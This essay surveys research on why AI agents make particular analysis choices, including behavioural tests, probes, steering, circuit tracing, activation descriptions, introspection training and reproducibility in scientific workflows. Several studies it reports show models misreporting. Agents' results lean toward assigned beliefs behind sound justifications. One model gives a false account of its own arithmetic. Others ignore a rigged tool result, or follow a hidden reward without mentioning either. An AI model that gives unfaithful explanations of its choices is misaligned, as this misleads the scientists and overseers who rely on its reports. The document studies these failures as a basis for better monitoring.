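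Memory can also explain a model's choice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting the user's code to MATLAB, a language for numerical work. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so they attribute the error to a strong habit of plotting sine waves in MATLAB. No single edit to the data would have revealed this habit.

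These replies do not answer the objections to every test. If either of two factors alone would have produced the same choice, changing them one at a time will not detect the influence of either. A successful test shows what the choice depends on, but not how the model computed it.

### Sound reasons for opposite conclusions

Such tests take many runs, so a researcher may prefer to read an agent's reasons and judge whether they are sound. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) shows that this can reveal little about why the agent reached its conclusion.

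The study covered four questions on which human researchers disagree, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and another 20 received a statement of the opposing belief, making 160 agents in total. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. Agents working on the same question had the same data. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, learning from the results as it went, and then picked one of the 100 to report.

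On all four questions, the agents' findings leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. Agents given a pro-immigration belief tended to find that immigration increases support for welfare, while those given the opposite belief tended to find a decrease. The average gap between their estimates was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. A gap of 0.008 appeared even when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with support for welfare.

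The gap was close to zero in the first round. It grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they picked which analysis to report.

After a round of criticism and revision, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. Human reviewers with advanced statistical training assessed a sample of 40, three to each analysis, without knowing the agents' beliefs or that the analyses came from AI. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them, or 78%, though the reviewers often disagreed, so this figure is fairly uncertain. The gaps between the two sides remained when Miao and colleagues counted only the analyses that had passed the AI review.

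In one example from the traces, two agents with opposing beliefs ran simple regressions and found almost the same slight negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add fixed effects for country and survey wave. Country fixed effects control for stable differences between countries, so the analysis compares each country with itself over time.

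A statistician would accept that reason for adding fixed effects. It applied equally to the other agent's regression, but that agent did not raise it in the passage Miao and colleagues quote. Adding fixed effects was also not a reliable way to get the answer that suited the agent's belief. Across 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, those with country fixed effects were somewhat less likely to give a positive result. The problem the agent found was real, but its belief seems to have affected whether it looked for one.

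The study by Miao and colleagues shows that a sound justification is weak evidence about the cause of a choice. Only the assigned belief differed between the two groups of agents, so it must have caused the average difference in their conclusions, yet reviewers found most of the analyses in both groups acceptable. The results can't show how many explanations were unfaithful, because Miao and colleagues did not ask the agents why they had made their choices or count how often the traces mentioned the assigned belief.

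Scientists often say what they expect to find when they ask for an analysis. A prompt that begins "We think this drug activates immune genes" could have a similar effect to an assigned belief, and the agent's reasons for each step might still be good.

### A worked test of one choice

In an invented example, an agent analysing bacterial RNA needs an aligner, the program that matches reads to a reference genome. Its list of tools has Bowtie 2 first and STAR second. It picks Bowtie 2 and writes, "I chose this aligner because the genome has no introns."

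Introns are stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy, so one RNA read from a mouse may match two distant pieces of the genome. STAR can split the read to match both pieces, but Bowtie 2 can't. Bacterial genes rarely have introns of this kind, so the agent gave a good reason for using Bowtie 2.

To test whether the stated reason also caused the choice, a researcher runs the original prompt in 20 new sessions. Another 20 sessions use a genome and reads from a mouse instead of the bacterium. The last 20 use the bacterial data again but put STAR first in the list of tools. The researcher keeps the tool descriptions the same throughout, because inflated claims in a description can lead a model to choose the wrong tool, as Anand and Chattaraj found in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026).

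Suppose the agent picks Bowtie 2 in 18 of the 20 original runs, 15 of the 20 mouse runs and 5 of the 20 runs with STAR listed first. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures the effect of a cue as the rate of choosing a tool when the cue is present minus the rate when it is absent. The effect of a genome without introns is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and the effect of listing Bowtie 2 first is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Of these two cues, only the order of the list matters by Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds.

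So the agent's explanation was mostly wrong, although its choice was right for the bacterium. It usually picked Bowtie 2 in the mouse runs too, where it would have lost many of the reads that span introns. Nobody would have noticed this problem from its work on the bacterium.

With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the genome effect is √(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 0.12, so the 95% margin is roughly 23 percentage points either way. The order effect has the same margin. The researcher can be confident that the order matters, because its effect is probably at least 42 points, but the genome could also have an effect of up to 38 points. Halving the margin would take about 80 runs of each version.

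Other counts would have led to different conclusions:

| Original | Mouse | STAR listed first | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 17 | The genome was the main cause, as the agent wrote |
| 18 | 6 | 7 | Both mattered, so the explanation was incomplete |
| 18 | 17 | 18 | Neither mattered much on its own, and the cause may be a habit from training or something else in the prompt |

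Even the counts in the first row would not prove that the agent's choice depended on introns. Replacing a bacterium with a mouse changes many things at once, and STAR and mice probably appear together so often in a model's training data that it might switch to STAR for that reason alone. A better test would use an unnamed organism and change only the sentence that says whether its genes have introns. The researcher should also try an irrelevant change, such as a new folder name. If that reduced the count from 18 to 11, the agent's choice would be too unstable for the other differences to be strong evidence.

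The explanations from all these runs are also worth reading. If the agent writes "the genome has no introns" about a mouse, it is repeating a stock phrase. If it picks STAR for the bacterium and praises its handling of introns, it is probably giving a textbook reason for whichever aligner comes first.

The counts show how the agent tends to choose in this situation, but not whether the order of the tools affected its choice in the original session. The agent still picked Bowtie 2 in 5 of the 20 runs with STAR listed first, so it might have picked Bowtie 2 in the original session whatever the order.

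## What looking inside the model can show

A model's internal activity might show what happened in one particular session, which repeated runs can't. A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a series of layers that each add something to them. Everything the model writes comes from these activations, so whatever made the agent trim at 20 in a particular session should be somewhere in them. Anyone with the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the exact text of that session can rerun it through the model and get practically the same activations.

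To find the cause of a choice in a model's activations, a researcher has to find the activations that represent a possible cause, such as the 20 in the old script, and then show that the model used them. The model might represent both the script and the quality plot but use only one. Researchers usually check this by changing those activations and seeing whether the model writes a different number.

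### Predicting the call

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from a language model's activations. To build one, researchers typically run many prompts through the language model, record the activations at the last token of each prompt, and fit a logistic regression to the known answers. They then test the probe on new prompts.

Before a model has written anything, probes can predict whether a request needs a tool and whether the model will call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random request that needs a tool higher than a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.) A model can need a tool and not call it, so *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate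 probes to predict whether the model would call one. These also did clearly better than chance at most layers.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models' activations to predict which tool a request called for. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool to get a "tool vector", then matched each new request to the most similar vector. When the candidates were ten similar tools, this method identified the right tool for 43% to 77% of requests, depending on the model. A separate program given only the text of the request did so for 75%. A request to match bacterial reads to a genome, for example, already suggests Bowtie 2, so accurate predictions from activations may reflect the subject of the request rather than the model's decision.

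To test whether a probe detects the model's coming choice or only the subject of the request, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools. This sometimes changed the model's choice although the request stayed the same. A probe that detects only the subject can't distinguish the two orders. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe's prediction matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times, so the activations contained some information about the coming choice. For Qwen 3 4B, both counts were 76, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were too close (92 and 80) to pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

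Probes might also help predict mistakes. Wrong calls were more common when a request was about equally similar to two tool vectors, and this signal predicted them with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. But a rule that used no information from the model, only whether at least two tools on the list had example requests, scored 0.72 to 0.75. A laboratory that used such a signal without comparing it with a simple rule could easily believe, wrongly, that it was monitoring the agent's reasoning.

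### Changing the call

Steering tests whether activity affects the choice, by changing the activity while the model runs. If h is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, and v_A and v_B are the vectors for two tools, Wu and colleagues replaced h with

h + α(v_B − v_A)

where α sets the strength. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two, with Bowtie 2 at (2, 5) and STAR at (6, 1). The difference is (4, −4). With α at 0.7, a request at (2, 5) moves to (4.8, 2.2), which is much more like STAR. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

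The experiment used 15 invented tools, which gave 210 ways to steer a model from one tool to another. Steering switched the eight main models to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of these cases, while random changes of the same size did so in at most three. Most of the intended tools didn't suit the request, so the experiment measured control over the choice, not the quality of the result. The method depended heavily on the tools' names. With 150 tools, success fell to 20% to 25% on the three models tested, mostly because many names began with the same word and the change affected only the first token of the answer.

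At the last layer, steering mostly just made the model more likely to write a particular tool's name, which reveals little about how it chooses. In the middle layers, however, 92% to 100% of the switches remained after Wu and colleagues removed the part of the change that directly promoted tool names. They also copied activity from a request for one tool into a request for another. The part of that activity along the steering direction accounted for 30% to 84% of the effect, so the models seem to use this direction even without steering, along with other activity that the tool vectors don't capture.

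Sometimes the more important choice is whether to run a tool at all. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect, so the pairs don't show how often one word matters. They averaged the difference in layer 24 activations between the two versions to get a single vector. Adding it made the model start a tool call on all the "discuss" prompts held back for testing, and subtracting it stopped the calls on all the "write" prompts.

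Gong and colleagues found that the model was likely to call a tool even without a verb such as "write", mainly because the prompt included a template showing how to format a call. With a neutral verb, the average probability of a call was 85%. Verbs such as "write" mostly left this unchanged, while verbs such as "discuss" reduced it to 0.4%. An agent that explains a call by citing the needs of the data would therefore probably omit a major cause, since few people would think of a formatting template as a reason to run an analysis.

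Parameter values have been much harder to steer than the choice of tool. Wu and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 3 4B from "Tokyo" to "Paris" as the value of an argument while keeping the tool the same, and failed in all 30 trials. They made the change only at the end of the prompt, and suggest that values depend on the details of the request in a way that a choice from a fixed list does not. Steering at the point where the model writes the value might work better, but they didn't try it.

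### Tracing a computation

Circuit tracing starts from an output and works backwards, whereas probes and steering begin with something the researcher already suspects. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model. It has 30 million "features", only a small fraction of which are active at a time, and a feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the active features influenced one another and the next token. They added "error nodes" for the activity that the replacement did not reproduce, removed minor connections, and grouped similar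 features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement, they then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check whether its output changed as expected from the graph.

The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

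The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum as near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9 and leads to an answer ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method, saying it "carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph for that conversation had the same features as the simpler graph, and no step for carrying.

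The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but the rest described a method that people use rather than the one the model used. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text but learns to add through a separate process. The textbook reasons that models give for their settings could arise in the same way.

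In a more encouraging medical example from the same work, the reason the model gave was a real cause of its answer, at least in outline. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. It explained that the symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion changed to asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

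These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. In another medical example, the model suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was comparing possible diagnoses.

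### Putting activations into words

Reading a graph takes expertise and time, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In principle, a scientist could give one of these models the activations from just before the agent wrote 20 and ask where the number came from.

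An activation oracle's answer might be little more than a good guess. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer would then reveal no more about why the model made its choice than a person could infer from the prompt. Oracles can also leave out concepts that are present in the activations, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes.

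Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dealt with the lack of known answers by training two models together. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt version and h̄ the average activation, their measure of success is

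FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carry a lot of information but by no means all of it.

In one of their cases, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that number instead of the tool's output. An attribution graph, made by a method much like Lindsey and colleagues', supported this. Both numbers influenced the answer, but 491 had the stronger effect. A log of this session would show a successful tool call followed by an answer, and a reader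 would naturally assume that the call had produced the answer.

Another case is closer to the question about the 20, because the model had to pick a number. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the formula affected the choice through activity that the descriptions had captured. However, the example is artificial, and the model's behaviour was sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

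The descriptions' main weakness is that they contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. This makes the descriptions less useful for explaining parameter choices, because "the model is copying a setting from a file" is a theme, but the file's name and the setting's value are details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing those by other means.

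### Training models to report on themselves

It would be simpler if the agent could describe its own activity correctly. To train it to do so, researchers need examples in which they know the right answer.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created the answers themselves. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Each decision-maker picked whichever option scored higher on

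Σᵢ ωᵢ oᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's normalised value for it. If natural light has a weight of 80 and ceiling height −40, for example, a flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 52 on those two attributes and beats one with 0.6 and 0.1, which scores 44. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 such choices without showing them the weights. They estimated the weights the models had actually learned from a further 5,000 choices, and asked the models in separate sessions how heavily they weighed each attribute.

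They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tried decision-makers for whom the models had learned no weights and relied on their existing preferences instead. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models guessing the learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
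| Learned weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Learned weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models can't have guessed the learned weights from common sense, because the weights were random, or worked them out by looking back at their choices, because those were in other sessions. Common sense could have helped with the existing preferences, so those results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The improvement still suggests that the skill carries over to decisions outside the training, but all the decisions were of the same general kind, with two options and a few numerical attributes.

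*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but points out that the models may have recalled a stored fact about themselves rather than observed the decision as they made it. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they did not rule this out. An accurate stored fact would still be useful for many purposes, such as telling users that an agent gives far more weight to a program's popularity than to its speed. But it would describe the agent's habits, so it wouldn't help if an old script had overridden those habits on one occasion.

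Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got their answers by experimenting on the model. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, removed the hint, and recorded whether and how the answer changed. In another, they replaced some of the model's activations while it completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with activations from a sentence about Rome, and recorded the new answer. They trained a copy of the model to predict these results, along with a different model for comparison:

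| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were exactly right. The untrained model nearly always predicted that removing the hint would make no difference, but removing it did make a difference in about half of the cases. Training improved the predictions a great deal. Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own behavior better than Llama learned to predict Qwen's, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining its own computations. The tests used new examples, but Li and colleagues trained separately for each kind of question, so the results don't show that a model trained to report the effect of hints could also report the effect of, say, an old script.

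A model can report its internal state accurately without basing the report on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active a given neuron was at a given word. The researchers could read the correct values directly from the network. After ordinary training the reports were very accurate. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random number, the reports often did not match the new value, particularly for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other information, which Tang and colleagues call "causal bypass".

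An agent trained to explain its cutoffs could go wrong in the same way. If the quality plot was the real cause in most of the training examples where quality fell towards the ends of the reads, the agent could learn to cite the plot whenever quality fell. It would explain similar examples correctly but give the wrong explanation for any such folder where it had copied the script.

Tang and colleagues' remedy was to include overwritten values in the training. The quantity they minimised was

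L = w L_natural + (1 − w) L_overwritten + β L_drift

The first two terms are the errors in reporting natural and overwritten values, w sets the balance between them, and the last term penalises changes to the model's general behaviour. This fixed most of the problem and made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar text. The skill also carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers missing from the training, so a model that can report on some of its activity can't necessarily report on the rest.

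Larger models may have some of this ability without special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, showed the most of it. Both are now old, so current models may do better. Tang and colleagues caution that many such tests plant an artificial signal in the model. They say the model might notice this signal only as something odd, which needn't help it report activity that arises naturally.

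### Could a laboratory use these methods?

No published study appears to have traced the choice of a parameter value in a scientific workflow to its cause inside a model. In the work on tool calls, the closest attempt is probably the failed one to change "Tokyo" to "Paris". The experiment would not be hard to design. A researcher could run the trimming task twice, once with a 20 in the old script and once with a 25, and copy the model's activations at that number from the second run into the first. If the agent then wrote 25 in the first run, it was using the number in the script to choose the value.

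But editing the script and running the agent again would give much the same answer with far less work, and would work with any model. Looking inside is more useful when there is nothing in the prompt to edit. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions suggested that the model was treating them as native Russian speakers, which led the researchers to faulty training examples where the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Only the model's developer could have traced the problem to its source, because that required access to the training data. A habit of trimming at 20 could have a similar origin.

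Tracing can also help when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, a case that behavioural tests can miss. A graph can contain both paths, as it did in the Dallas and rigged code tool examples.

The biggest practical obstacle is that all these methods need the model's activations, and a laboratory that uses Claude or GPT over the internet gets only text. It could switch to a model with downloadable weights, but most of the experiments on tool calls used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and the findings don't transfer easily between models. When Wu and colleagues applied a vector from Gemma directly to Qwen, it never changed which tool Qwen chose. A laboratory might have to repeat the work for each model it adopted.

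Scientific workflows are also much longer than most of these experiments. Gong and colleagues tested their vector in simulated customer service conversations with 16 to 43 tools and up to 15,690 tokens of context. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the tool calls, compared with all of them in the short coding prompts. Adding it produced a call in 70% of the cases where the model would have replied in text. Random changes had almost no effect, so the vector still influenced whether the model called a tool, but other factors evidently did too.

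Circuit tracing has a worse problem with length, because each graph explains only one token. An agent that makes 50 calls of 40 tokens each writes 2,000 tokens in its calls alone, and somebody would have to choose which to graph. Suppose a result depends on five settings, each with a one in four chance of yielding a satisfying graph. If those chances were independent, the researcher would understand all five choices in about one of every 1,000 analyses. The methods are better suited to investigating one suspicious choice than to documenting a whole run. Li and colleagues see trained self-reports as a quick starting point, but say that anyone using them in high-stakes settings must check them against more rigorous methods.

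Even a complete trace would not show whether the choice was right. When the tool was rigged, the model ignored the output it had been asked to use and gave the correct answer. Someone who knew only that the model had ignored the output could reasonably have distrusted the process and mistakenly rejected a correct answer as a result.

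## What missing reasons do to reproducibility

A laboratory can repeat an analysis without looking inside the model. If a saved workflow fixes the data, the tools, their versions and every setting, a computer will carry out the same steps whether the agent chose a cutoff of 20 because of the quality plot, an old script or a pattern learned in training. A rerun therefore doesn't seem to need the agent's reasons, which is a serious objection to searching for them.

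For reproducibility in the strict sense, the objection is right. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents recompute the main results of ten studies from a management journal's archive of data and code. The agents recovered all ten, and they didn't need to know why the original researchers had chosen their methods. (Gao and Xiao only picked studies whose files contained enough to do this, so the perfect score doesn't show how often published work can be rerun.)

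A rerun can succeed even when it repeats a poor choice. Baker and colleagues repeated the Paper2Agent demonstration with the same 1,000 tutorial cells on two computer systems, and the predictions differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵. However, the predictions were almost unrelated to the measured gene activity.

Reruns sometimes give different results, usually for technical reasons. When the same researchers grouped proteins from a malaria parasite by their structure, one program found 73 groups on a local computer and 76 on Galaxy's servers. They attribute the difference to the software environment or to how the program breaks ties when it divides work between processors. The main finding held, since about 97% of the proteins fell into groups found in all three countries studied. Tracing a difference like this requires a better record of the computing environment, and knowing why the program was chosen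 wouldn't help.

### Where a rerun is not enough

Most people who reuse a workflow want to run it on different data, so they need to know what each step was for to tell whether it still serves that purpose. The code for the mosquito cell study that Baker and colleagues reanalysed included a fixed list of 38 mitochondrial genes. The list is useless for another species, but a user who knows it was meant to find dying cells will know what to replace it with.

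Baker and colleagues met a similar problem when two agents analysed bacterial RNA with HISAT2, an aligner designed for genomes with introns. A researcher noticed this in the Galaxy history and had one of the agents switch to Kallisto, a program that matches reads to known genes. The two programs' estimates were very similar (a correlation of 0.96), but Kallisto typically took a minute per sample and HISAT2 about four to six. The history showed that HISAT2 had run, but recognising that it was a poor fit required knowing what the program is for.

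A person who adapts a workflow by hand needs only a justification for each choice. If the agent will adapt it, the cause of the original choice also matters, because an agent that chose HISAT2 by default may choose it again for the next bacterium.

Judging robustness also requires a justification for the choices made in an analysis, regardless of what caused them. In one of the studies that Gao and Xiao examined, the published conclusion held in 58% of acceptable analyses that used the authors' definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The 2% hardly matters if there is a good reason to prefer the authors' definition, but the conclusion is fragile if the two definitions are equally good. The answer depends on the merits of the definitions, so it would be the same if the authors had chosen theirs at random.

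A reviewer can often find an error by comparing what a step does with what it was supposed to do. One of Gao and Xiao's agents wrote an invalid procedure and labelled it a randomisation test. Another built a placebo test, which should find nothing if the method is sound, but let the real effect leak into it. Both tests would have produced plausible numbers, and a rerun would have reproduced them. A different agent caught the errors by checking the code against the purpose of each test.

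The cause of an error matters when someone wants to know how far the error spread. If an agent used the wrong genome because it copied the accession number from a web page, a reviewer should check whatever else came from that page, but if the agent wrote the number from memory, every accession number in the analysis is suspect.

A justification is least useful for detecting whether an analyst searched for a preferred result. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is usually lower in practice because analyses of one data set overlap, but the analyst can still report only the significant result, give a sound reason for each step and deposit code that runs. To detect the search, a reader needs to know about the other 19 tests and what led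 the analyst to choose this one. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agents with assigned beliefs gave acceptable analyses on both sides of each question, so checking their reasons would not have exposed the selection.

### Asking the model again

Rerunning a workflow repeats the saved steps, while asking the model to do the analysis again produces new ones. Software by Balaji and colleagues stores every answer a model gives and reuses it if the prompt, model and data haven't changed, so a rerun gives exactly the same output. To test whether the models would answer the same way twice, they have a separate procedure that starts with no stored answers.

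A model's answers vary partly because the software usually draws each token at random. If the first few lines of a script load a different package, much of what follows may change too. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw.

Even then, the scores can vary slightly because computers round numbers as they add them. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, and the discrepancies are larger in language models because they generally use less precise numbers. The discrepancies matter only when the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. They can then change which token the model picks, and the rest of the script follows from that choice.

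In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) measured how much this matters for a fairly ordinary data analysis, using 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. Each model had to combine 12 yearly files, identify people reappointed to the same position, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, test whether the rate was related to the number of appointments, and draw a graph. The study covered six models, four temperatures and two ways of giving the instructions, with ten attempts at each combination, or 480 attempts in total.

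The ten attempts often disagreed, and some did so even at a temperature of 0. The differences came mostly from how the models prepared the data. Some scripts left out files, and others sorted the records differently, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. The scripts also differed in how they treated the 1.5% of records with no organisation. A script can lose these records without any line that mentions them, because the Python package pandas drops rows with a missing group name by default when it groups a table.

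Most attempts found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but the estimated slope varied in size and direction. A few attempts would have led a reader to report a significant result. Cui and Alexander recommend running such an analysis several times and looking at the whole range of results.

The models in this study wrote their scripts without seeing any output, so an agent that can notice and fix problems might be more consistent. The study also covers only one task, but its instructions resembled those a manager might give a junior analyst. A researcher who writes "we asked the model to calculate reappointment rates" leaves the same decisions open. Saving the script preserves those decisions for a rerun, but anyone who repeats the request with new data gets a fresh set.

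### Thirty plans for one experiment

Baker and colleagues had 30 agents plan a reanalysis of the *Bacillus cereus* study, which would repeat the paper's comparison of this food-poisoning bacterium grown with and without added glucose. The agents had web access, the published paper and detailed instructions, but they disagreed about much more than the number of samples.

Only one of the 30 plans matched the published workflow. Across eight steps, the plans amounted to 18 different pipelines. Some differences are harmless, such as which program manages the workflow, so it is better to measure disagreement on the five choices that can change the results: the reference genome, the method for filtering out ribosomal RNA, the aligner, the gene annotations and the number of samples in the statistical model. There were 11 different combinations of these five choices.

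The paper was part of the problem because it didn't state how many samples the statistical model had used or which reference genome file. The bacteria belonged to a strain called ATCC 10987, but the paper's gene labels came from a related species, *Bacillus pacificus*. RefSeq, NCBI's collection of reference genomes, had withdrawn the strain's own genome while its classification was under review.

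The Claude agents chose the *B. pacificus* genome, and the GPT-6 agents chose the strain's own genome. The prompt may also have encouraged the GPT-6 agents to use only five samples, since it described the comparison as "5 samples total". The paper was missing two settings, and a saved workflow would have supplied both without explaining them. But a reader with that workflow still couldn't tell whether a different choice would be an error or a reasonable alternative.

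Baker and colleagues then had one agent from each company carry out the analysis. All three found that glucose reduced the activity of *nheB*, a toxin gene, and increased that of *entFM*, as the paper had reported:

| Model | Reference genome | Fall in *nheB* | Rise in *entFM* | Adjusted p-value for *entFM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | *B. pacificus* | 5.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 0.066 |
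| Claude Opus 5.5 | ATCC 10987 | 4.2-fold | 2.1-fold | 0.062 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Both | 4.5- to 5.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.022 or less |

The agreement is reassuring about the direction of the effects. It is weaker for *entFM*, which passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only in the GPT-6 run. (Claude's figures are smaller partly because its software pulls uncertain estimates towards zero.)

The reference genome mattered more for *cytK2*, a gene that encodes another toxin and isn't in the table. The *B. pacificus* genome has no copy of *cytK2*, so a program that matches reads to that genome can't find any activity in the gene. With the strain's own genome, Claude's run found between 548 and 1,420 read pairs from the gene in each sample. The published study had reported the toxin as unexpressed, which is what one would expect if the study had used the *B. pacificus* genome.

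Rerunning the published workflow would therefore probably give the same wrong answer about *cytK2* every time. A stated reason might have prevented this. If the paper had explained that it used a relative's genome because the strain's own was unavailable, a reader could have asked which genes the two genomes don't share.

Claude's run also shows that a plan can't replace a record of what was done. All ten Claude plans had chosen the *B. pacificus* genome, but the agent that did the work used the strain's own genome.

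### People disagree too

The same problems arise with human researchers. In the best-known experiment, by Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give dark-skinned players more red cards. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

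Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces support for social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Balaji and colleagues point out that the choices and other features identified in that study explained only 2.6% of the variation, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about financial markets. The variation between teams' results was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Gao and Xiao estimate that the work took about 27 person-years.

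Gao and Xiao ran a similar experiment with 150 Claude agents for $1,558. The agents used ten years of trading data for one investment fund to test six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation in the answers about volume, but for two of the other hypotheses, no single choice explained more than 17%.

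It may therefore be easier to find out why agents disagree than why people do, at least for some questions. But this is partly because the agents explored fewer options. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used a method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao suspect this is partly because their instructions asked for an average change per year. The agents' choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one statistic, and all the Opus agents used another.

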